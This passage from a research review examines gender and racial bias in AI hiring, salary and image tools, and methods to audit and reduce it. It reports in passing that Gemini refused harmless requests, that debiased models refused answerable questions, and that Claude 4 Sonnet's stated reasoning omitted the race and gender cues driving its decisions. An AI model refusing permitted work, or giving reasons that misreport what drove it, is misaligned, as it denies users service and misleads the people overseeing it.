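The larger gap is harder to explain because the versions about couples change the gender of both people. The man has a girlfriend and the woman has a boyfriend, so the models may be harsher on men, more protective of women, or both. They may also treat physical force as more dangerous when a man uses it. In the public conflicts, only the narrator's gender changes, so the smaller gap is better evidence of a double standard. Adding same-sex couples would help to separate these explanations.

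The scoring model could have a gender bias of its own, but there is some evidence against this. When Si and colleagues replaced it with GPT-5.4, the gaps were in the same direction in 97.5 per cent of comparisons. Three human readers who did not know the narrator's gender also compared pairs of replies, judging, for example, which was more punitive. They agreed with the scoring model about 76 to 83 per cent of the time.

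### Why the findings differ

Audits of the same model can reach opposite conclusions. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six ethnic groups. The models answered first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. In all 10 combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. One of the models was GPT-4o-mini, which had favoured women in the hiring audit.

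| Task for GPT-4o-mini | Sign of group membership | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a phone interview | Name | Favours Black candidates by 0.61 points and women by 1.85 |
| Estimate a salary | Name, title, pronouns and descriptive words | $899 more for men, as an ordinary recruiter |
| Rate a tweet | Dialect | Better ratings for standard English |

The salary gap has more than one cause. The male résumés used words such as "decisive" where the female ones used words such as "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate in three of four models, but raised the senior expert's estimate in only one. Estimating a salary also differs from deciding whether to interview someone. A model might estimate a lower salary for a woman because it has learned that employers pay women less, and still recommend interviewing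 her.

Results can also depend on how researchers signal a person's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels. The experiment used 14.8 million prompts, and both the size and the direction of the bias changed with the signal, according to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). The same paper describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple tests. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants mattered about as much as their group.

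A sign may also fail to convey what the researchers intended. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group in a sample of their résumés. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the White versions only 8 per cent of the time. In most of the failed cases, they answered that they couldn't tell. A test meant to compare Black and White applicants may therefore be comparing Black applicants with applicants of unknown ethnicity.

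Small changes in wording can matter as much. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) asked models to write an email telling a job applicant the outcome of their application, without specifying whether to accept or reject them. When the prompt didn't mention qualifications, Mistral-7B accepted White women and White men about equally often, at 77.3 and 76.5 per cent. When the prompt described the applicant as "somewhat qualified", the rates were 42.9 per cent for White women and 52.8 per cent for White men.

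An and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, which accepted women about 27 per cent of the time and men about 25 per cent. Gao's audit, by contrast, found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. The reversal between older and newer models may therefore hold only for yes-or-no decisions about interviews.

### Does equal treatment of names show that a model is fair?

GPT-5.4-mini had no clear race gap in the hiring audit, and the range of −0.48 to +0.21 points rules out an average gap as large as the one among human employers. However, the model gave different answers to the two candidates in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4 per cent of the total, compared with 5.8 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo. The rejected candidate in each of these pairs lost an interview because of a change of name, even though the differences nearly cancelled out between the groups.

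Some of the split answers may have causes other than race. A model might react to a particular name, or give a different answer when it receives the same request twice. Researchers could test for this by adding pairs with two White names and pairs with the same name repeated. If those pairs split just as often, race would probably not be the reason.

Opposite biases can also cancel out in an average, as they did in some reward models' scores. Kline and colleagues found that employers contacted men and women equally often overall, but some companies favoured men and others women. A model could similarly favour men for some jobs and women for others. Auditors can check for this by analysing each type of job separately, although each result would then be based on fewer pairs.

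A model could also infer an applicant's race from details other than a name. Both candidates in each of Gao's pairs had attended the same school, so a model that marked down graduates of historically Black colleges would mark both down equally, and the audit would miss it. An audit could instead compare candidates from a historically Black college and an otherwise similar one, or vary the dialect of a cover letter. It should also use the employer's actual prompt, since realistic details about a company can bring back a bias that a simpler test misses.

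Even an audit that varied every such sign could miss a harmful rule that the model applies to everyone, such as the preference for continuous service that ISO/IEC describes. A man and a woman with identical résumés would get the same answer, so the model would pass. To find such a rule, an auditor needs to compare results across groups of real applicants and check whether the rule helps predict who would do the job well.

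## Can bias be reduced in the data and in training?

Developers can try to reduce a model's bias before they release it by changing the text or pictures it learns from, training it further on fairer examples, or adjusting particular parts of the trained network. All three approaches have lowered bias scores in experiments, but a change that lowers one score often raises another or makes the model less capable.

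### Filtering harmful text

The earliest remedy is to leave prejudiced text out of the training data. Some filters remove any passage that contains a word on a banned list, while others use a small model to score passages for hate or toxicity. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters on English web text. One was a list of sexual vocabulary that developers used to clean C4, a well-known training dataset.

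The researchers looked at sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The sexual-vocabulary list had flagged 76.8 per cent of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). Two annotators then read a selection of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that a filter had flagged.

These figures don't prove that the list treats similar sentences differently, because web pages about transgender people may contain more sexual vocabulary. Two students did the annotation, and the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. Still, the audit gives good reason to check whose text a filter removes. Filters also miss a lot of harmful text. A separate safety model found 2,948 sentences with toxic language or harmful portrayals that all four filters had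 passed. No filter for hateful language would remove "The nurse said that she was tired", although many such sentences together teach a model a stereotype.

Filtering can also remove useful knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models. Removing individual tokens worked as well as removing whole documents and did less damage to other abilities. In their largest models, removing tokens meant that learning about medicine took 7,000 times as much computing power. Stereotypes may be harder to filter out this way because they mostly use ordinary words, while medicine has its own vocabulary.

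A model trained on some toxic text may be easier to correct. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that models produced more toxic text as the toxic share of their pretraining data rose from 0 to 20 per cent. But using prompts or adjusting the models' internal signals to reduce toxicity worked better on models trained with 10 per cent toxic data than on models trained with clean data. The experiment measured toxicity, so the result might not hold for stereotypes. The approach also works only if the correction stays in place, which nobody can guarantee for an open-weight model.

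### Rebalancing the data and swapping words

Developers can also change the proportions of their sources instead of removing text. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on different mixtures of two large text collections. On StereoSet, where 50 is neutral, the models trained on a single collection scored 60.97 and 61.92. A model trained on a mixture with three-quarters of its text from the second collection scored worse than both, at 63.49. They also tried leaving out one source at a time, and every omission they tried raised the StereoSet score for religion and the CrowS-Pairs score for physical appearance. Some of these differences may be due to chance, and the results give developers little basis for predicting how a new mixture will affect bias.

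Counterfactual augmentation is more targeted. For every sentence that contains a gendered word, a program adds a copy with the gender swapped:

- Original: "The nurse said that she was tired."
- Added copy: "The nurse said that he was tired."

In the earlier invented collection, "she" was four times as common as "he" in such sentences. The copies would make the two pronouns equally common. Training would then push the model towards giving them equal probabilities, but the model would predict the original text less well.

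Testing this in pretraining takes a lot of computing time, so *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) used small models that learn from about 100 million words. Training one took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Words for men made up 2.07 per cent of the training text and words for women 1.03 per cent. Adding the swapped sentences enlarged the text by about 59 per cent.

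The augmented model learned some features of language more slowly but nearly caught up when trained longer, and its bias did not keep growing as the ordinary model's did. In a control experiment, duplicating the same number of random sentences without swapping anything caused the same drop in performance but reduced bias only slightly, so most of the benefit came from the swaps. The small models responded to existing bias corrections much as BERT did, but BERT is far smaller and simpler than a current chat model.

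Augmentation can reduce one bias while another grows. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), augmentation lowered the CrowS-Pairs gender score of Llama 2, an older Meta model, from 60.30 to 58.33, but its race score rose from 67.60 to 71.40. The pattern was the same on StereoSet.

Swapping gendered words also produces some false sentences, such as "He gave birth to twins", and it is harder in languages with grammatical gender. In French, "un chanteur" (a male singer) becomes "une chanteuse", and adjectives may have to change too.

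Lan's team proposes an alternative that doesn't need a fixed list of words. They use prompts to find which groups a model associates with a situation, then train it to make similar predictions for all of them. This moved BERT's gender score on CrowS-Pairs from 58.01 to exactly 50, the neutral score. The overall score of a smaller model, TinyBERT, fell from 58.16 to 46.22, so it ended up favoring anti-stereotypical sentences. The method also worked on French models, but the researchers wrote new French prompts and trained those models separately, so the result doesn't show that a correction made in English carries over to French.

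### Training on preferred answers

After pretraining, developers can show a model pairs of answers, one fair and one biased, and train it to favour the fair one. A common method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which needs no separate reward model. For a fair answer f and a biased answer b, the training penalty is:

−log σ( β [ log(p(f)/p_ref(f)) − log(p(b)/p_ref(b)) ] )

Here p is the model's current probability of an answer, p_ref is its probability before this training, and β is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The penalty falls as the fair answer gains probability relative to the biased one. But the formula doesn't identify the stereotype behind a pair, so the model may learn only to avoid certain wordings.

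*Acmite* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several corrections for gender bias on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. BiasDPO and GenderAlign train the model on preferred answers. The paper's own method, also called Acmite, adds a stereotype to the prompt and trains the model to answer as if the stereotype weren't there. It then applies the correction only when a user's request resembles a known stereotype.

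| Version of the model | BBQ accuracy, answer not in the text | BBQ accuracy, answer in the text | CrowS-Pairs (50 is neutral) | StereoSet (50 is neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.37% | 89.42% | 59.06 | 67.45 |
| BiasDPO | 95.66% | 86.85% | 59.38 | 65.97 |
| GenderAlign | 87.17% | 62.13% | 60.62 | 67.02 |
| Acmite | 89.54% | 90.09% | 55.63 | 64.39 |

BiasDPO made the model better at declining to guess but slightly worse at answerable questions, and barely changed its CrowS-Pairs score. With GenderAlign, the model did much worse on the answerable questions, getting more than a third of them wrong. Acmite reduced both association scores, though both remained well above 50. Acmite's developers ran the comparison, so it might do less well in an independent test.

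Training a model directly on a bias test can raise its score on that test while making it worse in other ways. *I Can Debias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that retraining all of a model's parameters on BBQ questions brought its BBQ accuracy to nearly 100 per cent, but its score on general ability fell to about 30 per cent. LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model, avoided that drop. It raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous questions from 66.57 to 96.64 per cent, though the model's fairness score in open-ended writing fell from 95.15 to 90.88. Models trained only on questions without an answer in the text also learned to refuse questions they could have answered.

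### Training image models towards a target

A preference pair compares two outputs, but a target such as 20 per cent women applies to a whole set of pictures. One way to train towards such a target is to have the model generate a batch of pictures of software developers and use a classifier to label the people by gender. A program then calculates which pictures would have to change for the batch to match the target, and training adjusts the model accordingly. A separate penalty can keep other features of the pictures close to the originals.

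A reward model that always scores women higher, like the one Cai and colleagues built for videos, keeps pushing in one direction, so further training could overrepresent women. If training uses a target instead, the push stops once the batch matches it.

However, the result depends on the classifier. With the error rates in the earlier example, a model whose measured share of women reached 50 per cent would actually be drawing women 53.5 per cent of the time.

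### Strengthening or editing neurons

Some methods change only a few of a network's neurons, the simple units whose activations carry information through it. Most of these methods suppress neurons that seem to cause biased answers. KnowBias, released in January 2026, instead strengthens neurons that help a model recognise bias (Pan, Raj and colleagues, *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, 2026).

The researchers ask the model 45 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is racial bias to believe that one race is better at solving problems. For each neuron, a program gradually raises the activation from zero to its normal level and adds up the effect on the probability of the right answer. The program selects the neurons that have a large effect across many questions. It then multiplies their activations by a fixed number whenever the model generates text, so the model needs no retraining.

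The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B before and after the change. StereoSet's combined score is 1 if a model always prefers sensible sentences to nonsense and has no overall preference for stereotypes.

| Test | Ideal score | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, answer not in the text (size of bias) | 0 | 0.034 → 0.003 | 0.064 → 0.048 | 0.009 → 0.001 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.5 | 0.568 → 0.580 | 0.613 → 0.536 | 0.573 → 0.621 |
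| StereoSet, combined score (sentence-to-sentence part) | 1 | 0.541 → 0.618 | 0.783 → 0.882 | 0.822 → 0.913 |

Seven of the nine scores improved, but the CrowS-Pairs scores for gender and religion got worse. Across three models, KnowBias had the best average rank of the eight methods tested. It also did less harm to general ability than most of the others, although Llama 3.1's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 61.1 to 58.4 per cent.

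One of the paper's examples shows why a better score may not mean better behaviour. A model had to choose a continuation for a sentence about an Eritrean man. Before the change, it gave a probability of 0.84 to the continuation in which he took food to a homeless shelter and 0.11 to the one in which he looked for a car to steal. Afterwards, both were 0.50. Pan and colleagues present this as a success because the two continuations are now equally likely, but the model has become more than four times as likely to describe the man as a thief.

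In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) took the more common approach of disabling biased neurons. They searched the input to the network's last layer for neurons that link words such as "nurturing" with one group, then held those neurons' activations constant. With the better of their two versions, Llama 3.1's accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous questions rose from 54.50 to 74.46 per cent, while its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 91.18 to 88.95 per cent.

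They also show mathematically that the size of the change in a model's output limits how much its bias can change. In the extreme case, a model that answers at random has almost no bias. An older method moved Llama 3.2 towards this extreme. It reduced the model's preference for gender stereotypes from 82 to 45 per cent, but the model then chose a sensible sentence over an irrelevant one only 66 per cent of the time, down from 98. A bias score is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of the model's ability.

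*I Can Debias* combines the two approaches by finding neurons whose activity differs between a model's biased and unbiased answers and retraining only those, which hold less than 2 per cent of the model's parameters. Llama 3.1's accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 76.40 to 98.20 per cent, and its scores for open-ended writing and general ability rose slightly. The training questions also came from BBQ, so the small gain in open-ended writing is a better guide to what users would notice.

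### Does the correction have to come in pretraining?

Yahia and colleagues conclude that bias can be corrected effectively only during pretraining, because ordinary post-training left stereotypes almost unchanged. Gao and colleagues found in a hiring audit that older and newer models favoured opposite groups, and they suspect that post-training caused the reversal. Both could be right, because Yahia's team measured associations and Gao's team measured decisions.

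Suppose a pretrained model's associations add 2 points to the score of an applicant with a White name. Post-training then teaches the model to add 3 points for a Black name when the request looks like a hiring decision. The White applicant's 2-point advantage becomes a 1-point disadvantage, although the association is as strong as before. In a task that doesn't trigger the adjustment, such as rating the intelligence of a tweet's writer, the original advantage would return. This would fit the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which favoured Black names in the hiring audit but rated the writers of tweets in African American English as less intelligent.

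*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) provides some direct evidence that post-training can change what a model writes while leaving what it has learned in place. Tam compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, using tweets by members of the US Congress to find a pattern of activations that separates Republican from Democratic text, then measuring it on 84 prompts. After post-training, the range of scores was less than a quarter as wide. The pretrained model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the finished model gave a neutral description of the policy. But the pattern remained, and strengthening it could still make the finished model write partisan text. The study covers only party politics in one small model, so it supports the explanation only by analogy.

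Other audits also find that a model's bias depends on the task. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models. When asked to match a description with a racial group, the models refused 13.6 per cent of the time if the description was negative and 3.4 per cent if it was positive. When they did answer, they almost always chose the stereotype. The researchers, who work for the AI security company Enkrypt AI, argue that models resist stereotypes in obvious tests and reproduce them in subtle ones. Their results don't fully fit this claim. Choosing who should receive authority or resources is an obvious test, yet 98 per cent of the models' answers to it were stereotypical, compared with 81.5 per cent when they completed sentences.

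The wording of a job advertisement can affect how a model treats candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that some open-weight models favoured non-White candidates when an advertisement used inclusive language, but that these candidates did worse when it used coded language about cultural fit.

Neither side has established its claim about causes. Yahia and colleagues studied ordinary post-training, but methods designed to reduce stereotypes, such as Acmite, lowered association scores somewhat. None of the 25 pretraining data mixtures that Yahia and colleagues tested removed the bias either. Gao and colleagues say only that their results are "consistent with" an effect of post-training. They point out that models that favour Black names also tend to favour women, as would be expected if one process caused both. But the models also differ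 in size and pretraining text, and the differences in text could have had the same effect.

The information developers publish about their models doesn't show whether training reduces bias. Meta describes how it post-trained Llama 3.1 in several rounds, using example answers, the best of the model's own answers, and DPO, but not what each step did to bias. Anthropic's near-perfect BBQ score for Claude Opus 4.6 measures only the finished model. A better test would run the same hiring audit on one model at every stage, from the end of pretraining to the final version. Researchers could already do this with OLMo 2's published checkpoints. Since a pretrained model may not follow instructions, they could compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" for each applicant.

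## Can bias be corrected once a model is in use?

Some corrections need no retraining. A company that builds a product on a finished model can change the model's instructions, edit its inputs, or have people check its outputs. If the company runs an open-weight model itself, it can also alter the model's activations as the model generates output. Changing the sampling settings or asking for several answers at once can make outputs more varied, but these methods don't reliably remove a skew.

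### Telling a model not to discriminate

The simplest correction is an anti-bias prompt, which tells the model not to let race, gender or similar characteristics affect its answer. In StereoTales, an instruction to avoid stereotypes left most of the harmful associations in place, but such instructions seemed to work better when models were making decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) cites two experiments from 2023 in which simple prompts removed most race and gender gaps. Karvonen and Marks reproduced that result, then made the test more realistic.

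The researchers used 111 real résumés of IT workers and changed only the names and pronouns, so that each candidate appeared to be a Black or White man or woman. Each model decided whether to interview the candidate. The researchers tried four anti-bias instructions and averaged the results. One instruction was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another told the model neither to favour nor to penalize historically disadvantaged groups. In the simple version of the test, the average race gap was below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models.

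Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. The anti-bias instructions stayed the same, but the gaps grew. Mistral Small 24B's race gap rose from 1.9 to 11.6 points, and three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever the added details produced a clear bias, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Even when told not to favour disadvantaged groups, Gemini approved 52.9 per cent of Black candidates and 42.1 per cent of White ones.

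Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. When the commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, the race gap mostly disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. With one of the instructions, GPT-4o then approved 12.6 per cent of Black candidates and 6.3 per cent of White ones, a gap of only 6.3 points, but one that made Black candidates twice as likely to get an interview. The diversity language on Meta's careers page might have encouraged the bias, but the gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted it.

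These gaps are several times larger than most of those in Gao's hiring audit. However, Karvonen and Marks tested one type of job with 111 résumés, so their figures for any single instruction are imprecise, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Other researchers have also found prompts unreliable. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested several kinds of anti-bias prompt and found none that worked consistently across models. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two such prompts in hiring, and neither worked. Most models in that experiment rated women as more qualified than men but recommended lower pay for them, so an instruction that shifted both results towards one gender would have widened one of the two gaps.

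### Why reading the model's reasons is not enough

An employer who reads a model's reasoning may still miss its bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for references to race or gender, both by keyword and with GPT-4o as a reviewer, and found none. They then examined a test in which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning, approved Black candidates and women 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's name and pronouns, but race or gender never appeared in the reasoning as a factor.

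In one of these cases, the résumé described about 20 years of IT work, mostly in the military. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it treated the same background as a lack of modern technology experience and rejected him. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one of them, so only a paired audit would reveal the inconsistency.

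Requiring models to give reasons doesn't reliably reduce the bias either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested models on hiring decisions in Singapore, found that requiring short explanations slightly increased the average departure from the ideal result. On the study's scale, the average rose from 0.201 to 0.222 when models compared candidates directly and from 0.702 to 0.759 when they scored and shortlisted them. The effect varied between models and tasks.

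### Removing names

Employers can also delete names, pronouns and photographs from a résumé before giving it to a model. This works with any model, including one the employer can use only over the internet. It removes the signs of group membership that most paired audits vary.

Other details can still reveal a person's group. Karvonen and Marks took résumés without names and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from one with mostly White students (Georgetown or Emory). With the details about Meta in the prompt, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral Small both favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. The colleges may also differ in prestige, so race might not explain the whole gap. *Small Changes, Big Impact* also found bias in anonymised résumés that contained only subtle social and cultural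 clues.

Removing every clue would remove much of the résumé. A candidate's college, languages and voluntary work may all be relevant to the job, and the writing style could reveal a dialect even if those were removed.

### Correcting the activations

Karvonen and Marks therefore tried to remove the information inside the model, so that nobody would have to find every clue in the text. They used a method called affine concept editing, which works as follows at each layer of the network:

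1. Run the model on texts that differ by group, such as descriptions of Black and White people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies. Then rescale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction, u, along which the two groups differ.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, which is called its projection. The point halfway between the two projections is the neutral value, b.
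4. Whenever the model is in use, move each activation, v, so that its projection equals b:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the projection of v onto u. Suppose the two groups' averages have projections of 3 and 1, so b is 2. If two activations have projections of 2.8 and 1.1, the formula lowers the first by 0.8 and raises the second by 0.9, so both end up at 2. They no longer differ along u, and their components at right angles to u stay the same. For example, if u is (1, 0), the activation (2.8, 5) becomes (2, 5).

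The midpoint is a safer target for the projection than zero because it lies within the range the model normally uses. In the example, zero is outside the range between the two groups. Setting the projection to zero would be simpler, but in early tests this damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

The researchers used a set of short invented scenarios, published by Tamkin and colleagues in 2023, to find the directions for race and gender, then applied the correction to the real résumés. The table shows the results for prompts that included the details about Meta, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. A positive gap means the model favoured Black candidates. MMLU is the general knowledge test.

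| Model | Race gap, simple test | Race gap with company details | Race gap after correction | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | +0.5 | +2.1 | −0.5 | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | +10.3 | +0.2 | −3.71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.5 | +3.8 | +0.5 | −1.11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +1.9 | +11.6 | −0.6 | −0.10 |

After correction, the average gap for race or gender stayed below 2.5 points in every setting the researchers tested. This included the test that used colleges to signal race, even though the correction came from texts that signalled it in other ways. Results varied more between individual instructions. With one, the corrected Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

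The correction also changed how strict some models were. Gemma-3 12B had approved about 59 per cent of Black candidates and 48 per cent of White ones. After the correction, it approved 67 per cent of all candidates, more than either group's earlier rate. Mistral Small's overall approval rate fell from 39.7 to 32.9 per cent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but closing a gap between two groups wouldn't by itself move both groups' rates in the same direction. An employer would have to check how many candidates a corrected model approves as well as how evenly it treats them.

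Only someone who can read and change a model's activations can use this method. An employer could apply it to an open-weight model on its own computers. A customer who sends résumés to a commercial model receives only the answers, so the model's developer would have to make the correction. Karvonen and Marks could therefore show that the commercial models were biased but couldn't test the method on them. Their study also covered only two racial groups and two genders.

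### How well similar corrections work elsewhere

Researchers call changes of this kind activation steering, and the results vary. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that steering reduced dialect bias more than prompting did in all six models tested, with no sign of damage to unrelated abilities. But the models' preference for standard English, as measured by the probabilities they gave to text, fell by only 7 to 21 per cent. *Bias after Prompting* instead replaced the output of the 10 most biased attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between words) with their average output, which reduced the rate of biased choices from 34 to 27 per cent.

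Choosing a direction from group averages may be part of the problem, because that calculation doesn't measure whether the model's decisions will be equal. *DSO* (2025) found that existing steering methods had limited success in equalising outcomes between groups. It proposes finding the adjustment that best balances fairness and ability through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many changes and keeps those that score well. This is closer to retraining, although the model's own parameters stay the same.

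Removing a characteristic can also remove an ability that users need. *GGSS* (2026) applied steering to models that interpret pictures. Scores on a general test fell by about 2 per cent or less, but at the strength that reduced bias most, the models largely lost the ability to report the targeted characteristic, such as apparent gender, from a close-up of a face. This loss might be acceptable in software that screens applicants but not in software that describes photographs to blind people. A weaker setting kept the ability and much of the reduction in bias.

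A direction may also carry more than one kind of information. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) applied a similar correction to a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They point out that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and a direction found for one characteristic may include unrelated information. This overlap could explain why Gemma-3 12B became more lenient towards everyone.

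Bias can also persist inside a model whose answers look fair, as Tam found with party politics in Llama 3.1. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) compared activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for sentences by beginners to find a direction in the activations that represents expertise. Shifting a small Gemma model's activations along this direction raised the share of job candidates it would hire from 49.6 to 74.6 per cent, and shifting them the other way lowered the share to 24.8 per cent. In three small open-weight models, a person's stated race, gender or income could change this internal estimate of expertise even when the answers showed no difference. In one model, the estimate was higher for White and Black people than for Hispanic and Asian people, while in another it was high for Black, Hispanic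 and low-income people.

### Adding diversity to requests for pictures

The company behind an image generator can correct a skew by rewriting requests before they reach the model. When a user types "a software developer", for example, a hidden step might sometimes change this to "a woman who develops software". If the step adds a woman to a share r of requests, and the model otherwise draws women in a share m of its pictures, the new share is:

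r + (1 − r) × m

In the invented example from the start, m was 5 per cent. Adding a woman to 16 per cent of requests would raise the share of women to about 20 per cent, which matches the workforce. Doing so for 47 per cent of requests would raise it to half. The company can change r at any time without retraining the model, but the rewriting step also has to recognise when a request already determines who should appear.

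A diversity correction that ignores context can create new errors, as Google's Gemini app showed. In early February 2024, Google added a feature that could generate pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon found it produced historically inaccurate pictures, including Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to draw white people. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". Google paused the feature about three weeks after its launch.

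Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. He didn't say whether the tuning involved rewriting requests, retraining the model or both.

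Google first turned off pictures of people altogether, and Raghavan promised extensive testing before their return. Testing only ordinary requests would have missed both faults, so the developers also needed to try historical scenes and requests that named each ethnic group.

### Do people catch biased advice?

Many companies leave the final decision to a person, partly in the hope that the person will notice and reject biased advice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people, who chose candidates for 16 kinds of job. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The main candidates were equally qualified men, some White and the others from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how biased they were.

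Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often. When the AI favoured either group, they chose that group up to 90 per cent of the time. Under some conditions, the advice influenced even people who considered it poor or unimportant. Taking an implicit association test before the task made participants 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, so some preparation may help. But the participants had little time, their choices didn't affect a real company, and the candidates were equally qualified, which gave participants little reason to overrule the AI.

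Professionals followed the advice less closely in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, chose one applicant from each pair, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with advice which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

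Participants chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55 per cent of the time, even when the grades were far apart, and they followed the generic system, which discriminated, as often as the fair one. This weak influence still changed which gender they favoured. People who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair system favoured neither gender, and those with the generic system favoured men. The fair system didn't remove nationality bias, because participants also followed their own preferences. These systems were simple statistical predictors, so a chatbot that gives fluent reasons might have more influence.

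Evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs at the Danish recruitment company Jobindex, where Kaya works. For each job, an AI system recommended candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could use its list and then search for more people, or search without it. The researchers divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates and a lower figure means women were less likely to be selected.

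| How candidates were selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no human review | 0.699 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters searching without the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters using the list and their own searches | 0.854 |

Human review therefore reduced the gap in the AI's recommendations but didn't close it. The advantage of combining the list with a search is less certain, because recruiters chose when to use the list and may have used it for different kinds of job. The AI's own recommendations were slightly more balanced for those jobs, at 0.710. The baseline was everyone with an available CV, whether or not they suited the job, so equal rates wouldn't necessarily be right for each vacancy. The AI was a recommender system, not a generative model.

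Jobindex's recruiters contacted women less often than men even though they could not see candidates' names, photographs, ages or genders. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the AI may have learned its bias from earlier decisions made when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

### When people keep the AI's bias

Biased advice can affect people's judgement even after they stop using the AI. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, gave people a simulated medical task with help from an AI that made systematic errors. When the participants later did the task alone, they repeated the AI's errors.

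The same researchers tested a remedy in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026). Participants classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased according to whether dark or light cells were more common. They judged 60 pictures with the AI's help and then 25 without it. In the first experiment, with 175 students, some participants were told that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time and others that it was right 80 per cent of the time. The two statements mean the same thing, but participants told about the errors were less likely to follow bad advice and picked up less of the bias. A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also helped.

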